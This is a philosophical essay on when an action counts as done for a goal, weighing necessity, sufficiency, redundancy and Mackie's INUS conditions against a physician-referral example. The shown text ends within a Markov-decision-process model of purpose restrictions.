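# When a step counts as being for a goal: necessary, redundant and interchangeable actions

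## What does it mean to say that a step was for a goal?

People reach most of their goals through sequences of steps, and they explain the steps by citing the goals. For example, someone buys flour to bake a cake, or takes the early train to catch a boat. A step is one action in such a sequence, and a goal is a result that an agent acts to bring about, whether or not it happens. A step is *for* a goal when the agent takes it in order to bring the goal about. It is not enough for the goal to be one of the step's effects. Philosophers discuss this relation in terms of intention, purpose, and means and ends. Lawyers and auditors need it too, because many rules permit an action for one purpose and forbid it for another.

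Saying which steps in a sequence were for its goal is harder than it looks. Small variations on a single medical example raise problems for two tempting answers: that only the necessary steps were for the goal, and that every step in a successful sequence was.

### One referral, four versions

A physician works at a hospital and also owns a private practice, which tests for bone damage using a new technique for extracting information from X-ray images. The physician sees a patient, takes an X-ray, and sends the patient's record, including the X-ray, to the private practice. The physician says this was to reach a diagnosis, but the hospital's auditor has noticed that the physician stands to profit. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies (Full Version)* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) uses this example to study rules that allow an action only for a particular purpose.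 US medical privacy law allows the transfer if it was for treatment, the hospital restricts outside consultations to legitimate purposes, and the insurer pays only if there was a medical reason.

This case has four versions. In the *only-route* version, the referral is the only available way to reach a diagnosis. In the *either-or* version, either the referral or an MRI scan would be enough for a diagnosis, and the physician makes the referral without ordering a scan. In the *clear X-ray* version, the X-ray already shows the problem clearly, but the physician sends the record anyway. In the *double-test* version, the physician makes the referral and orders the scan, and either alone would be enough.

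The either-or and clear X-ray versions are Tschantz and colleagues' own. (Their earlier report, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), has a choice between two specialists instead of between a specialist and a scan.) The physician gives the same reason in all four versions, but how the referral relates to the diagnosis varies.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

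Much of the modern discussion of "in order to" starts from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes three senses. Someone who is told that the cafeteria is serving french fries may ask "Why?" to get evidence, such as a sign that said so. Someone who asks why the lights went out wants to know the cause, such as a blown fuse. Someone who asks why a lecturer suddenly walked out wants to know the lecturer's reason, such as that he needed more coffee. Anscombe meant the third sense.

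An agent can reject the question "Why?" by saying "I was not aware I was doing that." For example, a physician who pressed the wrong key and unknowingly sent a record has no reason to give for sending it. But "For no particular reason" does answer the question. Singh explains in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* that Anscombe compared it to answering "None" when somebody asks how much money is in your pocket. So a person can act intentionally without a goal. A person can also act for a reason that is not a goal, as when "He killed my father" explains a killing by a past event. An answer names a goal, in the sense that matters here, only if it gives something the action is meant to bring about.

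Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has worked out that better men would come to power if they died. He has told the pumper all this. If we ask why the man is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is operating the pump. He is operating it to fill the cistern, filling the cistern to poison the people in the house, and poisoning them to bring the better men to power. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay built around the passage, stresses that these need not be separate actions and may be several true descriptions of one. The word "because" puts the descriptions in order. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* puts it, the man moves his arm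 because, "and not just, and", he is operating the pump.

The physician's steps are separate actions spread over an afternoon, but asking why the physician takes each one links them. The physician takes the X-ray, for example, to give the practice something to read. Asking why leads from a step to its goal, and Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, notes that this reverses the order of planning, which starts with the goal and works out the steps.

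Anscombe also held that we can say someone does P in order that Q only if he cannot accept "But if P, Q won't happen" while keeping that intention. A physician who admits that the practice cannot read this kind of X-ray can no longer claim to have sent it there for a diagnosis. The condition is weak, because it still allows the agent to believe that Q would happen without P. The physician in the clear X-ray version could accept that a diagnosis was coming anyway and still meet it.

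### Goals, mere effects and foreseen side effects

As the man pumps, his arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one spot the shadow looks like a face. The pump also clicks in a noticeable rhythm. These are only effects of his pumping, which he may not know about, and they are not part of the chain of answers.

An effect the agent knows about is a harder case. Suppose the pumper knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. Anscombe held that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional. The poisoning is then a foreseen side effect, because he does not pump in order to bring it about. She did not conclude that people can settle their intentions by announcing them, and she thought it absurd that a bomber could make the shedding of innocent blood "accidental" by silently directing his intention elsewhere.

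A test that relies less on the agent's word comes from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. An intended effect, according to Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, supplies at least part of the agent's reason for acting, and if it does not occur, the action has at least partly failed. A foreseen side effect can fail to occur without the action's failing in any respect. Duff's example is a Mr Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Even if Barrett was certain that people would die, he did not act in order to kill them, since the plan would have succeeded just as well had everyone survived. (Duff still holds him fully responsible for the deaths, and is willing to say that he brought them about "intentionally". That is a wider notion than acting in order to bring something about.)

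Applied to the physician, the test is whether the referral would have failed, from the physician's point of view, if the practice had earned nothing from it. If so, the fee was a goal, perhaps alongside the diagnosis; otherwise it was a welcome side effect. The test is useful for deciding which effects of a given step were goals, but the four versions raise the converse problem of deciding which steps were for a given goal.

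### Necessary, sufficient, redundant, interchangeable, back-up

A step can serve a goal without directly causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) lists several ways a step can serve a goal: flicking a switch causes the light to come on, playing one measure is part of playing the sonata, registering for a conference meets a precondition for attending, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have spoiled the school year. The terms below apply to all of these.

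A step is *necessary* for a goal when no available route reaches the goal without it. *A semantics for means-end relations* (Hughes, Kroes and Zwart, 2006) borrows an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which a hut will not become habitable unless someone heats it. The referral is necessary in the only-route version but not in the others.

A sequence of steps is *sufficient* when it reaches the goal. When people call a single step sufficient, they usually mean that it is sufficient given what is already in place. The private practice works only on X-rays, so sending the record before taking the X-ray would have achieved nothing. Hughes and colleagues also distinguish means that will produce the end from means that only may. Their model includes a starter's pistol that sometimes misfires, so pulling the trigger may not start the race. Many medical tests, likewise, may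 or may not achieve their goal.

A step is *redundant* if we can remove it from a given sequence, leave the rest unchanged, and still reach the goal. We call this the leave-one-out test. Tschantz and colleagues later build this test into a formal model of planning. In the either-or version, the physician made the referral and ordered no scan. Without the referral there is no diagnosis, so the referral was not redundant. It was not necessary either, because the physician could have chosen the scan instead, a change that the leave-one-out test does not allow. In the clear X-ray version, the referral is redundant. In the double-test version, each test is redundant by itself, but the physician could not have dropped both.

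Whether a step is redundant also depends on how we describe the goal. A second opinion on a clear X-ray is redundant if the goal is to have a diagnosis, but the referral passes the test if the goal is the best possible diagnosis and the specialist's opinion would improve it. A physician under suspicion therefore has a motive to describe the goal in the more demanding way.

Steps are *interchangeable* when the agent must take one of them and any would work equally well. The referral and the scan are interchangeable in the either-or version. Unlike redundancy, which is judged within a sequence already laid out, interchangeability depends on the options the agent has beforehand.

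A *back-up* step is one that the agent takes in case another fails. Suppose the physician in the double-test version orders the scan because the new technique sometimes yields nothing. If the technique works this time, the scan turns out to be redundant, but it was still a back-up, because that term describes why the physician ordered it, whereas "redundant" describes its role in what happened.

### What the step does for the goal, and what the goal does to explain the step

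That last contrast applies generally, and much of the confusion about purposes comes from missing it. We can ask how a step helped achieve a goal, such as how a referral helped a physician reach a diagnosis. We can also ask how the goal explains the step, such as how the physician's aim of reaching a diagnosis explains the referral. The step may have been necessary for achieving the goal or only contributed to it, and the same distinction applies to the aim's role in bringing about the step.

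| | Necessity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| What the referral does for the diagnosis | No available route reaches a diagnosis without it | It plays a part in reaching the diagnosis, whether or not another route was open |
| What the aim of a diagnosis does to explain the referral | Without that aim, the physician would not have sent the record | That aim was part of the physician's reason, even if the fee would have been reason enough |

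Contribution is weaker than necessity, and it also differs from passing the leave-one-out test. The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality describes a doctor who is sure to give a patient Drug 1, which is enough to relieve the pain. If the doctor also gives Drug 2, it first neutralizes Drug 1 and then combines with it into a third drug, which relieves the pain. The patient would have been just as comfortable without Drug 2, but Drug 2 was still part of what caused the relief. Tschantz and colleagues write that in the clear X-ray version the referral does not contribute to the diagnosis, since the physician could reach one without it. They may well be right about that referral, but the drug example shows that their conclusion does not follow just from the fact that the physician could omit it.

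In the other direction, the agent's pursuit of the goal explains the step, since the goal itself lies in the future and may never be achieved. Philosophers disagree about what sort of explanation this is. Donald Davidson and his many followers think the agent's beliefs and desires cause the action. Anscombe, on Singh's reading, denied that reasons are causes and thought they make sense of the action from the agent's perspective. On either view, a step was not for a diagnosis just because the physician wanted one and the step led to it.

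Adding that the physician knew what the practice could do doesn't help either. Small (2022) makes this point in *The Practicality of Practical Inference* with Anscombe's example of a market in Hereford that sells good Jersey cows. Someone who wants such a cow will go there because of that fact, while someone who wants to ruin a farm might stay away for the same reason. Similarly, one physician who knows that the practice can read these X-rays would use it for the diagnosis, and another would use it for the fee.

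Either relation can hold without the other. If the physician in the only-route version sends every patient's record to the practice for the money, without considering what the X-ray shows, the referral is necessary for the diagnosis but was not made for it. If a physician who cares only about the patient makes the referral and the technique yields nothing, the referral was for a diagnosis even though it contributed nothing to one, as Tschantz and colleagues agree. A step can be for a goal even when it is a terrible means to it. In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020) imagine a president who launches a nuclear missile to get rid of a headache. They deny that the headache gives the president any reason to launch it, but they accept that the president acts for a reason.

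The physician says the referral was necessary, and the auditor says the physician would have sent the record anyway. Both may be right, because the physician is talking about what the referral did for the diagnosis, while the auditor is talking about why the physician made it.

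## Does a step have to be necessary for the goal?

A step can be for a goal without being necessary for it. In the either-or version, the physician has to do something, and the referral is a sensible thing to do, so it is for a diagnosis even though it isn't the only option. If a step were for a goal only when the goal needed it, the referral would be for a diagnosis only in the only-route version. Still, the view that a step must be necessary has a good deal in its favor. People often explain what they did by saying that they had to do it, and "I had to run to catch the train" sounds like a better explanation than "I ran to catch the train". Much of the view's appeal also comes from two books of the early 1960s.

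In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked whether behaviourist psychologists could explain human behaviour mechanistically, without mentioning purposes. He thought explanations by purpose rest on a special form of law, under which an event happens because it is required for some goal. For example, a cat creeps towards a bird because catching the bird requires creeping. The future catch doesn't have to cause the creeping, because whether the situation requires creeping is a fact about the cat, the bird and the grass between them, which an observer can establish before the cat moves.

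### What necessity adds to an explanation

The other book is von Wright's *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). His hut example has the form of an inference:

- A wants the hut to be habitable.
- It won't be habitable unless A heats it.
- So A must heat it.

In the chapter *'Good' and 'Must'*, von Wright distinguishes two kinds of means. A *productive* means brings the goal about, as opening a window cools a room. A *necessary* means is one the goal requires, whether or not it produces the goal. For example, someone may have to climb a ladder to fetch a book from the top shelf, but climbing the ladder doesn't by itself fetch the book. If a means is both productive and necessary, he calls it the *only* means. The hut inference depends on necessary means, since its second premise is about what will happen if A does nothing.

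Von Wright argues for necessity with the example of a man running down a street. We ask why he is running and learn that he wants to catch a train. We may accept this, or ask why he didn't take a taxi, which would also have got him there, probably faster. Suppose we then learn that there was no taxi, or that he had no money for the fare. Then he *had* to run, and von Wright holds that the explanation is complete. If an explanation cites a merely productive means, we can still ask why the agent used that one.

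Necessity also seems to make the action follow from the premises. Suppose a man wants to meet his fiancée's train, sees that he will be late unless he runs, believes he has a good chance if he does, and doesn't hurry. Von Wright held that the man has changed his aims. Perhaps he finds running undignified and would rather be late. He may still wish he could be there, but being there is no longer an end of his action. Von Wright concluded that the inference is logically conclusive, although no logic textbook contains it. Anscombe thought this confused logic with psychology. As Small explains, she held that logic can't force people to take the means they believe necessary, any more than it can force them to believe what follows from their other beliefs.

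Even without the compulsion, there is a formal reason why necessary means look like the proper subject of practical reasoning. Let G stand for "the goal is reached" and A for "the agent takes the step". If the step is necessary, then not-A implies not-G, which is equivalent to "if G, then A". So if we start from G as what is to happen, A follows from G and "if G, then A" by modus ponens. If the step is merely sufficient, the premise is "if A, then G", and A does not follow from that premise and G. Inferring A would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Small thinks that many philosophers restrict valid means-end reasoning to necessary means for roughly this reason.

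### When there is another way

Most goals can be reached in more than one way. Anscombe described a choice among several suitable alternatives as "by far the most common situation for anyone pursuing an objective". In her example, a man over 60 reasons that vitamin X is good for men of his age, that pigs' tripes are full of it, and that here are some pigs' tripes, so he eats some. He could have taken a vitamin pill or eaten from another dish, but he is still eating the tripes for his health. If we deny this because he had alternatives, we must also deny that nearly everything else people do for a reason is done for its goal.

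Von Wright's runner makes the point just as well. Put a taxi back in the street, and put the fare in the man's pocket. Running is no longer necessary, but if he runs past the taxi towards the station, he is still running to catch the train. Von Wright doesn't deny this. On his own account, someone who accepts "in order to catch a train" as an explanation takes the man to regard running as a productive means, and what the missing taxi adds is an answer to a further question, namely why he ran *rather than* rode. So von Wright's argument shows that necessity makes for a more complete explanation. It doesn't show that the man ran for the train only if he had to. (What explains a choice between equally good means is a separate problem, and sometimes nothing about the goal does.)

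A defender of the necessity view can try to save it by making the goal more precise, though Small doubts that this works in general. If the man ran when he could have taken a taxi, a defender would say, he must have had some reason, such as economy. Perhaps his real goal was to catch the train as cheaply as possible, and running was necessary for that. But people sometimes pick one of two adequate means for no particular reason. Even an agent who chose one way because it was more pleasant might have chosen the other because it was quicker, without abandoning any goal. The defence also risks being empty, since our only evidence that the agent thought one means better may be that the agent chose it.

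### "One or the other was necessary"

A more promising reply is that, in the either-or version, it was necessary for the physician to either make the referral or order the scan. More generally, Hughes and colleagues point out that if only finitely many actions might achieve an end, then doing one or another of them is a necessary means to it.

The philosopher John Broome uses this idea to defend the priority of necessary means. Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, explains the view with the example of someone who wants breakfast and could have eggs, yogurt or oatmeal. No particular dish is necessary, but eating one of them is, and according to Broome rationality requires the person to intend to eat one of them. A further requirement is to choose whichever means one believes to be best, so a person who believes eggs are best must choose the eggs.

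Brown objects that people seldom think of all the alternatives, and often don't know them. Someone may make eggs because eggs are the first thing that comes to mind, and their reasoning can still be sound. We could reply that the person must have eggs *or some other breakfast*. But that is close to trivial, and it leaves out the thought that led them to make eggs, which was that making eggs is a way of making breakfast.

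The necessity of having eggs or oatmeal also doesn't determine which to have. If they seem equally good, Broome's second requirement doesn't select either. The philosopher Sarah Paul accepts this consequence and holds that people then stop reasoning and merely "plump" for an option. That may be how they choose, but the eggs are for breakfast however the person settled on them, and the necessity of having *something* doesn't explain why the eggs in particular are for breakfast.

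The deeper problem is that "refer or scan" isn't one of the physician's steps. A. W. Price observes in *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) that "I do X or Y" describes the performance of one of two acts, since there are no disjunctive acts. So the reply shows that the physician has to take one of the options, but the question was about the option the physician took. A step also doesn't count as being for the goal just because it belongs to an option that would work. The physician could reach a diagnosis by making the referral, or by making the referral and repainting the waiting room. Both options would work, so this test would count the painting as being for the diagnosis, even though it is irrelevant to it.

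### When earlier choices are fixed

Another reply is that steps become necessary as time passes. Hughes and colleagues define a necessary means relative to the current state of the world, so an action that isn't necessary now may become necessary later. Suppose the hospital's scanner closes at five o'clock. At four, the physician doesn't need the referral to reach a diagnosis that day. At six, if no scan has been ordered, the referral is the only way left. Perhaps the necessity view fails only when we count alternatives that earlier decisions have already ruled out.

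This account fits some cases, such as the man running for the train. He could have left home earlier, and an hour before the train was due he had no need to run. But it doesn't cover the physician who sends the record at four, while the scanner is still free. If the same physician made a referral at six with the same thought in mind, it would be strange to say that only the later referral was for a diagnosis.

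The physician's own decisions shouldn't count as fixed, though a defender could argue that deciding against the scan leaves only the referral. The physician can still change their mind, so the scan remains available in the sense used in the definition of necessity. And if decisions did close off options, the decision to make the referral would by itself make the referral necessary.

If we instead hold all the physician's other steps fixed, including the later ones, we are applying the leave-one-out test, which a step can pass without being necessary.

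### Does sufficiency do better?

Anscombe held that what matters about a means is whether it will achieve the end, "not whether it is the only means". Brown and Small both take sufficiency to be more basic than necessity, even where a step is necessary. Brown imagines a burning house with someone's baseball cards inside. The owner must enter the house to save the cards, but that is no reason to go in if the cards will plainly be destroyed whatever the owner does. A necessary step is worth taking as a means only if there is some prospect of combining it with other steps to achieve the end. Similarly, Small says there is no use in starting a car's engine to drive to work if the garage door won't open.

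In 1966 the British philosopher Anthony Kenny tried to develop a logic of sufficiency. Ordinary rules of inference guarantee that we never pass from true premises to a false conclusion. Kenny proposed that the rules of practical reasoning should guarantee that we never pass from a plan that satisfies our desires to one that doesn't. He called the property these rules preserve *satisfactoriness*.

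The resulting *logic of satisfactoriness* reverses the inferences of ordinary logic. Here "G!" means "let it be the case that G". If G follows from A in ordinary logic, Kenny's logic lets us infer A! from G!. For example, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person who wants to hug someone may conclude, "Let me hug Fred." Facts can serve as extra premises. The fact that a referral will lead to a diagnosis, together with "the physician makes the referral", entails "there is a diagnosis". So a physician whose goal is a diagnosis may use that fact to infer "Let me make the referral." The same reasoning would have led just as validly to the scan, which is the result we wanted in the either-or version and couldn't get from the necessity view.

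Unfortunately, the logic also allows pointless additions. If "the physician makes the referral", together with the facts, entails a diagnosis, then so does "the physician makes the referral and repaints the waiting room". So the physician may infer, "Let me make the referral and repaint the waiting room." In general, if A achieves the goal, then so does A together with a pointless B, provided that B doesn't interfere. Anscombe thought it absurd that an arbitrary addition should follow from a goal, and took this as a sign that the approach was flawed.

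This isn't a conclusive criticism of Kenny's logic. Ordinary logic also permits silly inferences, such as from "it is raining" to "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese", and nobody gives it up on that account. A physician who wants only a diagnosis still gets one by making the referral and repainting the waiting room. The rules preserve satisfactoriness, as Kenny designed them to. But a sequence can satisfy a goal and still contain steps that were not for it, so we can't use the logic of satisfactoriness alone to identify which steps were.

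Testing each step separately doesn't always rule out the extras. Repainting the waiting room fails the test because it doesn't lead to a diagnosis on its own. Sending the record fails too, because the practice needs an X-ray to read, but it passes if we treat the X-ray as one of the facts. In the clear X-ray version, however, the facts already guarantee a diagnosis, and adding a premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. So "the physician repaints the waiting room", together with the facts, entails that there will be a diagnosis, and Kenny's logic licenses the painting even when it is tested alone.

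Hughes and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they defined a sufficient means as an action that the agent can do and that the end is sure to follow. By that definition, firing a starter's pistol is a means of making it true that 1 + 1 = 2. They considered adding that there must be some other action that might not lead to the end, which excludes the pistol. But suppose that somebody flips a light switch thirty times just before dawn, and this takes until sunrise. A single flip would have ended before sunrise, so the thirty flips pass the amended test as a means to daylight, although they have nothing to do with it. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the comparison has to be with an action that takes about as long, but they leave the matter open.

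Kenny's rules are also too strict in one respect. They don't let us infer "Let me start the engine" from the goal of driving to work and the fact that driving to work requires starting the engine, because starting the engine doesn't guarantee that the car will go anywhere. Anscombe said that the logic "curiously and comically excludes" such inferences. Kenny later partly accepted her criticisms. According to a passage Price quotes, he came to think that his logic dealt only with how states of affairs satisfy wants, and that on its own it was "useful only to fairy godmothers". He thought it also needed a logic of the description of action to apply to what people do.

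Small proposes replacing "if A, then B" with "doing A is a means of doing B". The two differ because running quickly is sufficient for running, but nobody runs quickly as a means of running. The proposal seems correct, and it excludes the painting, since repainting a waiting room is not a means of reaching a diagnosis. But its premise relies on the notion of a means, and we were largely trying to find out what makes one step a means and another an idle extra.

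### Patterns instead of single cases

In *Cognitive ethology*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1983) drew on Taylor to develop a version of sufficiency for animals. He begins with an animal built and placed so that if it soon does A, it will get G shortly afterwards. For example, a bear under a tree full of fruit is placed so that climbing will get it something to eat. Roughly, an animal has G as a goal if, for any action A, it reliably does A when A would bring it G and it is physically able to do A. An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would get it food and climb when climbing would.

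Bennett adds that the animal must have information about how it is placed. He could arrange to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and no animal would oblige him unless he somehow let it know. (An agent can also be misinformed, which raises separate problems.)

Taken literally, this generalization also has trouble with alternatives, because it implies that a bear with fruit above it and a carcass beside it would go for both. Bennett warns that he is leaving out many complications, and the natural fix is to say that the animal does at least one of the things that would work. The problem of unnecessary actions also returns, because if climbing will get the bear its food, so will climbing and growling.

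But a generalization covers many situations, so we can use it to separate the growling from the climbing, which we can't do by looking at one successful climb. Suppose we remove the fruit, let the bear see that it has gone, and put a carcass in the open. If the bear stops climbing and walks to the carcass, growling all the way, then the climbing depended on its usefulness for getting food and the growling didn't. Bennett recommends varying the conditions in this way to decide whether an animal has a goal at all. An animal that makes the same movement whenever it smells a leopard may look as though it is trying to escape. To find out whether it is, we have to see what it does when it has evidence of a leopard other than the smell, or when it needs a different movement to get away. If a simple rule connecting the smell with the movement covers everything the animal does, Bennett thinks we shouldn't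 attribute a goal to it.

### Larry Wright's "because"

The bear climbs *because* climbing will get it food. The American philosopher Larry Wright made this "because" central to his account of goals, in a 1972 article and a 1976 book. Wright kept Taylor's idea that a behaviour's relation to a goal explains why the behaviour occurs, but he weakened the relation from "required for" to "tends to bring about". Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, states the resulting account with two conditions. Behaviour B occurs for the sake of a goal G if (1) B tends to bring about G and (2) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

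This improves on both necessity and sufficiency. In the either-or version, the referral tends to bring about a diagnosis, even though a scan would have done so too, and the physician makes the referral because of that tendency. Repainting the waiting room doesn't tend to bring about a diagnosis. Wright's second condition also handles a case on which every earlier test fails, where the physician sends every patient's record to the practice for the money. The referral is useful for diagnosis, but that isn't why the physician makes it.

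The clear X-ray version is less straightforward, because "tends" is ambiguous. It could apply to referrals of this *kind*, which tend to lead to diagnoses, or to this *particular* referral, which makes no difference to whether there is a diagnosis because the X-ray has already settled it. If it applies to the kind, the referral meets Wright's first condition, and whether it was for a diagnosis depends on why the physician made it. A physician who didn't look closely at the X-ray and sent it off as a matter of routine to find out what was wrong seems to have acted for a diagnosis, which suggests that "tends" should apply to the kind.

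The "because" in Wright's conditions also raises problems. In an example from Koons, ice in a crack in a rock keeps the crack open, and the ice is there because the crack has stayed open. The ice is then there because it tends to keep the crack open, so by Wright's conditions it is there *for the sake of* keeping the crack open. Some philosophers respond that only things with a welfare can have purposes, which rules out ice.

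Restricting ourselves to agents doesn't solve the problem, because the same sort of loop can run through a person. An insomniac tosses and turns, which keeps him awake, and because he is awake he goes on tossing and turning. He isn't doing it in order to stay awake, since he wants to sleep. The tendency of tossing and turning to keep him awake doesn't figure in his reasons, whereas the physician sends the record with the diagnosis in mind. So the "because" has to go through the agent's own pursuit of the goal, which Wright's two conditions don't require.

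### Hopeless and unhelpful steps

Wright's first condition has also drawn an objection from Lowell Nissen's *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983), which argues that the analysis can't account for unrequired behaviour directed towards impossible goals.

An amateur mathematician is trying to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that this is impossible. The amateur begins by drawing a hexagon inside the circle, and does so in order to square the circle. But this step fails Wright's first condition, because nothing tends to bring about a squared circle, including drawing hexagons.

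It matters that the behaviour is *unrequired*. Someone might try to rescue the case by going back to necessity, and say that the hexagon was at least something that success would have called for. But the amateur could just as well have started with an octagon. A strict logician might say that for an impossible goal *every* step is necessary, since there is no way of reaching the goal without it. That is true in an empty sense, and it would make the amateur's cup of tea necessary as well. (Hughes and colleagues require a necessary means to have an attainable end in order to avoid exactly this.)

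Even when a goal is possible, a step taken for it may not help to achieve it. Mark Okrent, in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, notes that much of what agents do in order to achieve an end is counter-productive. A lion crouching in the grass to hide from a buffalo, for instance, may misjudge where the buffalo is and give itself away. The crouch was still for catching the buffalo, although it made the lion's chances worse. Okrent does hold that nothing counts as acting for ends unless most of what it does over time succeeds in its immediate aims, and a lion that almost never hid successfully would starve. But this requirement applies to the lion's behaviour as a whole, so a particular crouch can be useless or even counter-productive.

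A step can fail to raise the chance of its goal even when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose the new technique finds the problem 80% of the time and a scan finds it 95% of the time. The physician would otherwise have ordered the scan, but chooses the referral to spare a frightened patient the scanner. The referral lowers the chance of a diagnosis by fifteen percentage points compared with the scan, yet it is still for a diagnosis. Comparing the referral with doing nothing gives the expected answer here, but not in the clear X-ray version, where doing nothing would also have led to a diagnosis.

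If we keep Wright's second condition and drop the first, we have to say what feature of a step the agent is responding to, if not an actual tendency to bring about the goal. The obvious candidate is that the agent *believes* the step will help. That may be right, but it shifts the question from the facts about the sequence to the agent's view of it, and we should first find out how much the facts can settle.

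We need a factual condition that is weaker than necessity, so that the referral can qualify even when a scan was available, but stronger than membership in a sequence that works, so that repainting the waiting room can't. The referral and the painting both belong to a sequence that ends in a diagnosis. The obvious difference is that the rest of the sequence would still have led to a diagnosis without the painting, but not without the referral.

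## Is it enough that the step could not have been left out?

The leave-one-out test captures this difference between the painting and the referral. Long before anybody applied the test to purposes, philosophers used a version of it to explain what people mean when they call one event the cause of another.

### A needed part of an unneeded whole

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) starts with a house fire that experts conclude was caused by an electrical short-circuit. According to Mackie, they mean that the short-circuit, the inflammable material nearby and the lack of a sprinkler in the right place were together sufficient for the fire, and that the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. They can't mean that a fire required a short-circuit, since an overturned oil stove would also have started one, or that the short-circuit was enough by itself,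 since the house wouldn't have caught fire without the inflammable material or with a well-placed sprinkler. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*: an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient.

More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that:

- "A and X, or else Y" is necessary and sufficient for P;
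- A is not sufficient for P by itself;
- X is not sufficient for P by itself.

In the either-or version, let P be the diagnosis and A the referral. X is everything else on the route through the private practice, such as the X-ray, and Y is the route through the scanner. Neither the referral nor the X-ray leads to a diagnosis without the other. Together they are enough, although the scanner would also have been enough. The last of the three conditions is the leave-one-out test, since X is what remains without A.

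The word "necessary" in Mackie's label is slightly too strong, as he recognized. Some other factor might have taken A's place alongside the same X. A second specialist could have read the same X-ray, for example. So Mackie preferred to call a cause nonredundant "rather than necessary even in the circumstances". He took the term from the philosopher Michael Scriven, who wrote that "a ghost of necessity" remains: something had to complete the set, and the cause is what did. (Everyday speech doesn't help here. Mackie points out that we say "nothing but X will do" to mean that X is necessary, although taken literally it means that nothing other than X is sufficient.)

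### The test applied to the referral

Tschantz and colleagues borrowed non-redundancy from this literature to explain purposes. The referral passes the leave-one-out test in the only-route and either-or versions and fails it in the clear X-ray version, which are the answers we wanted. (The double-test version is a different matter.)

The test is different from asking what would have happened if the physician hadn't made the referral. Mackie took this second approach in a later book, where, according to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, "necessary in the circumstances" means that the effect would not have occurred if the cause had not. But in the either-or version, a physician who hadn't sent the record would presumably have ordered the scan, and there would still have been a diagnosis.

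In the 1965 article, Mackie discusses a criminal version of this problem. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but if they hadn't, the head of their organization would have sent others to do it. Mackie counts the boss's readiness to send others as one of the circumstances, so he has to admit that what Smith and Jones did was redundant, though he still regards it as the cause. The leave-one-out test avoids this result because we hold fixed the steps that people actually took. Nobody else went, so if we remove what Smith and Jones did, there is no crime.

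### A model of planning for one goal

The leave-one-out test is hard to apply when a step may fail or when a goal comes in degrees. A medical test might find nothing, and one diagnosis might be better than another. To handle these cases, Tschantz and colleagues treat the physician as someone solving a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty. It has five ingredients:

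- *States* are the situations the physician can be in, such as having an X-ray that shows the problem.
- *Actions* are what the physician can do, which here means taking an X-ray, sending the record or making a diagnosis.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another.
- *Rewards* are numbers that measure how well an action taken in a given state satisfies the purpose.
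- The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1. We multiply a reward by γ once for each step of delay, so that sooner is better.

The rewards represent a single purpose. If the purpose is treatment, a diagnosis earns something and the physician's fee earns nothing.

A *strategy* assigns one action to each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the physician can expect from then on, and an *optimal* strategy has the highest possible value in every state. Let V\*(s) be that highest value in state s. The value of taking action a in state s, and acting optimally afterwards, is then

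Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of V\* in the next state),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward.

An optimal strategy can still contain idle steps. To remove them, Tschantz and colleagues add an action called *stop*, which earns no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A strategy always prescribes the same action in the same state, so a physician who stops never starts again. An optimal strategy is redundant if another optimal strategy has the physician do the same things but sometimes stop earlier, and never later. Tschantz and colleagues hold that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan that satisfies the purpose as well as possible and has no redundant steps.

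Checking for redundancy doesn't require comparing whole strategies. An optimal strategy is non-redundant exactly when every action it prescribes, other than stopping, has a Q\* greater than zero. The physician can always stop and get zero, so no action in an optimal strategy has a negative Q\*. If an action's Q\* is zero, the physician could stop instead and lose nothing, so the strategy is redundant. If its Q\* is positive, stopping there would lose value, so no optimal strategy stops there.

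In Tschantz and colleagues' example, the X-ray shows the problem with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the physician can send the X-ray to the private practice, whose technique succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12 however the physician reaches it. The example doesn't specify the discount factor, so let's suppose it is 0.9.

| Situation | Action | Q\* |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray shows the problem | Diagnose at once | 12 |
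| The X-ray shows the problem | Refer, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| The X-ray is unclear | Refer | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 |
| The X-ray is unclear | Stop | 0 |
| The physician has made the diagnosis | Refer | 0 |
| The physician has made the diagnosis | Stop | 0 |

Taking the X-ray is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8.64), or about 10.5. A physician who plans only for treatment will therefore take the X-ray, diagnose immediately if it is clear, and refer the patient if it isn't.

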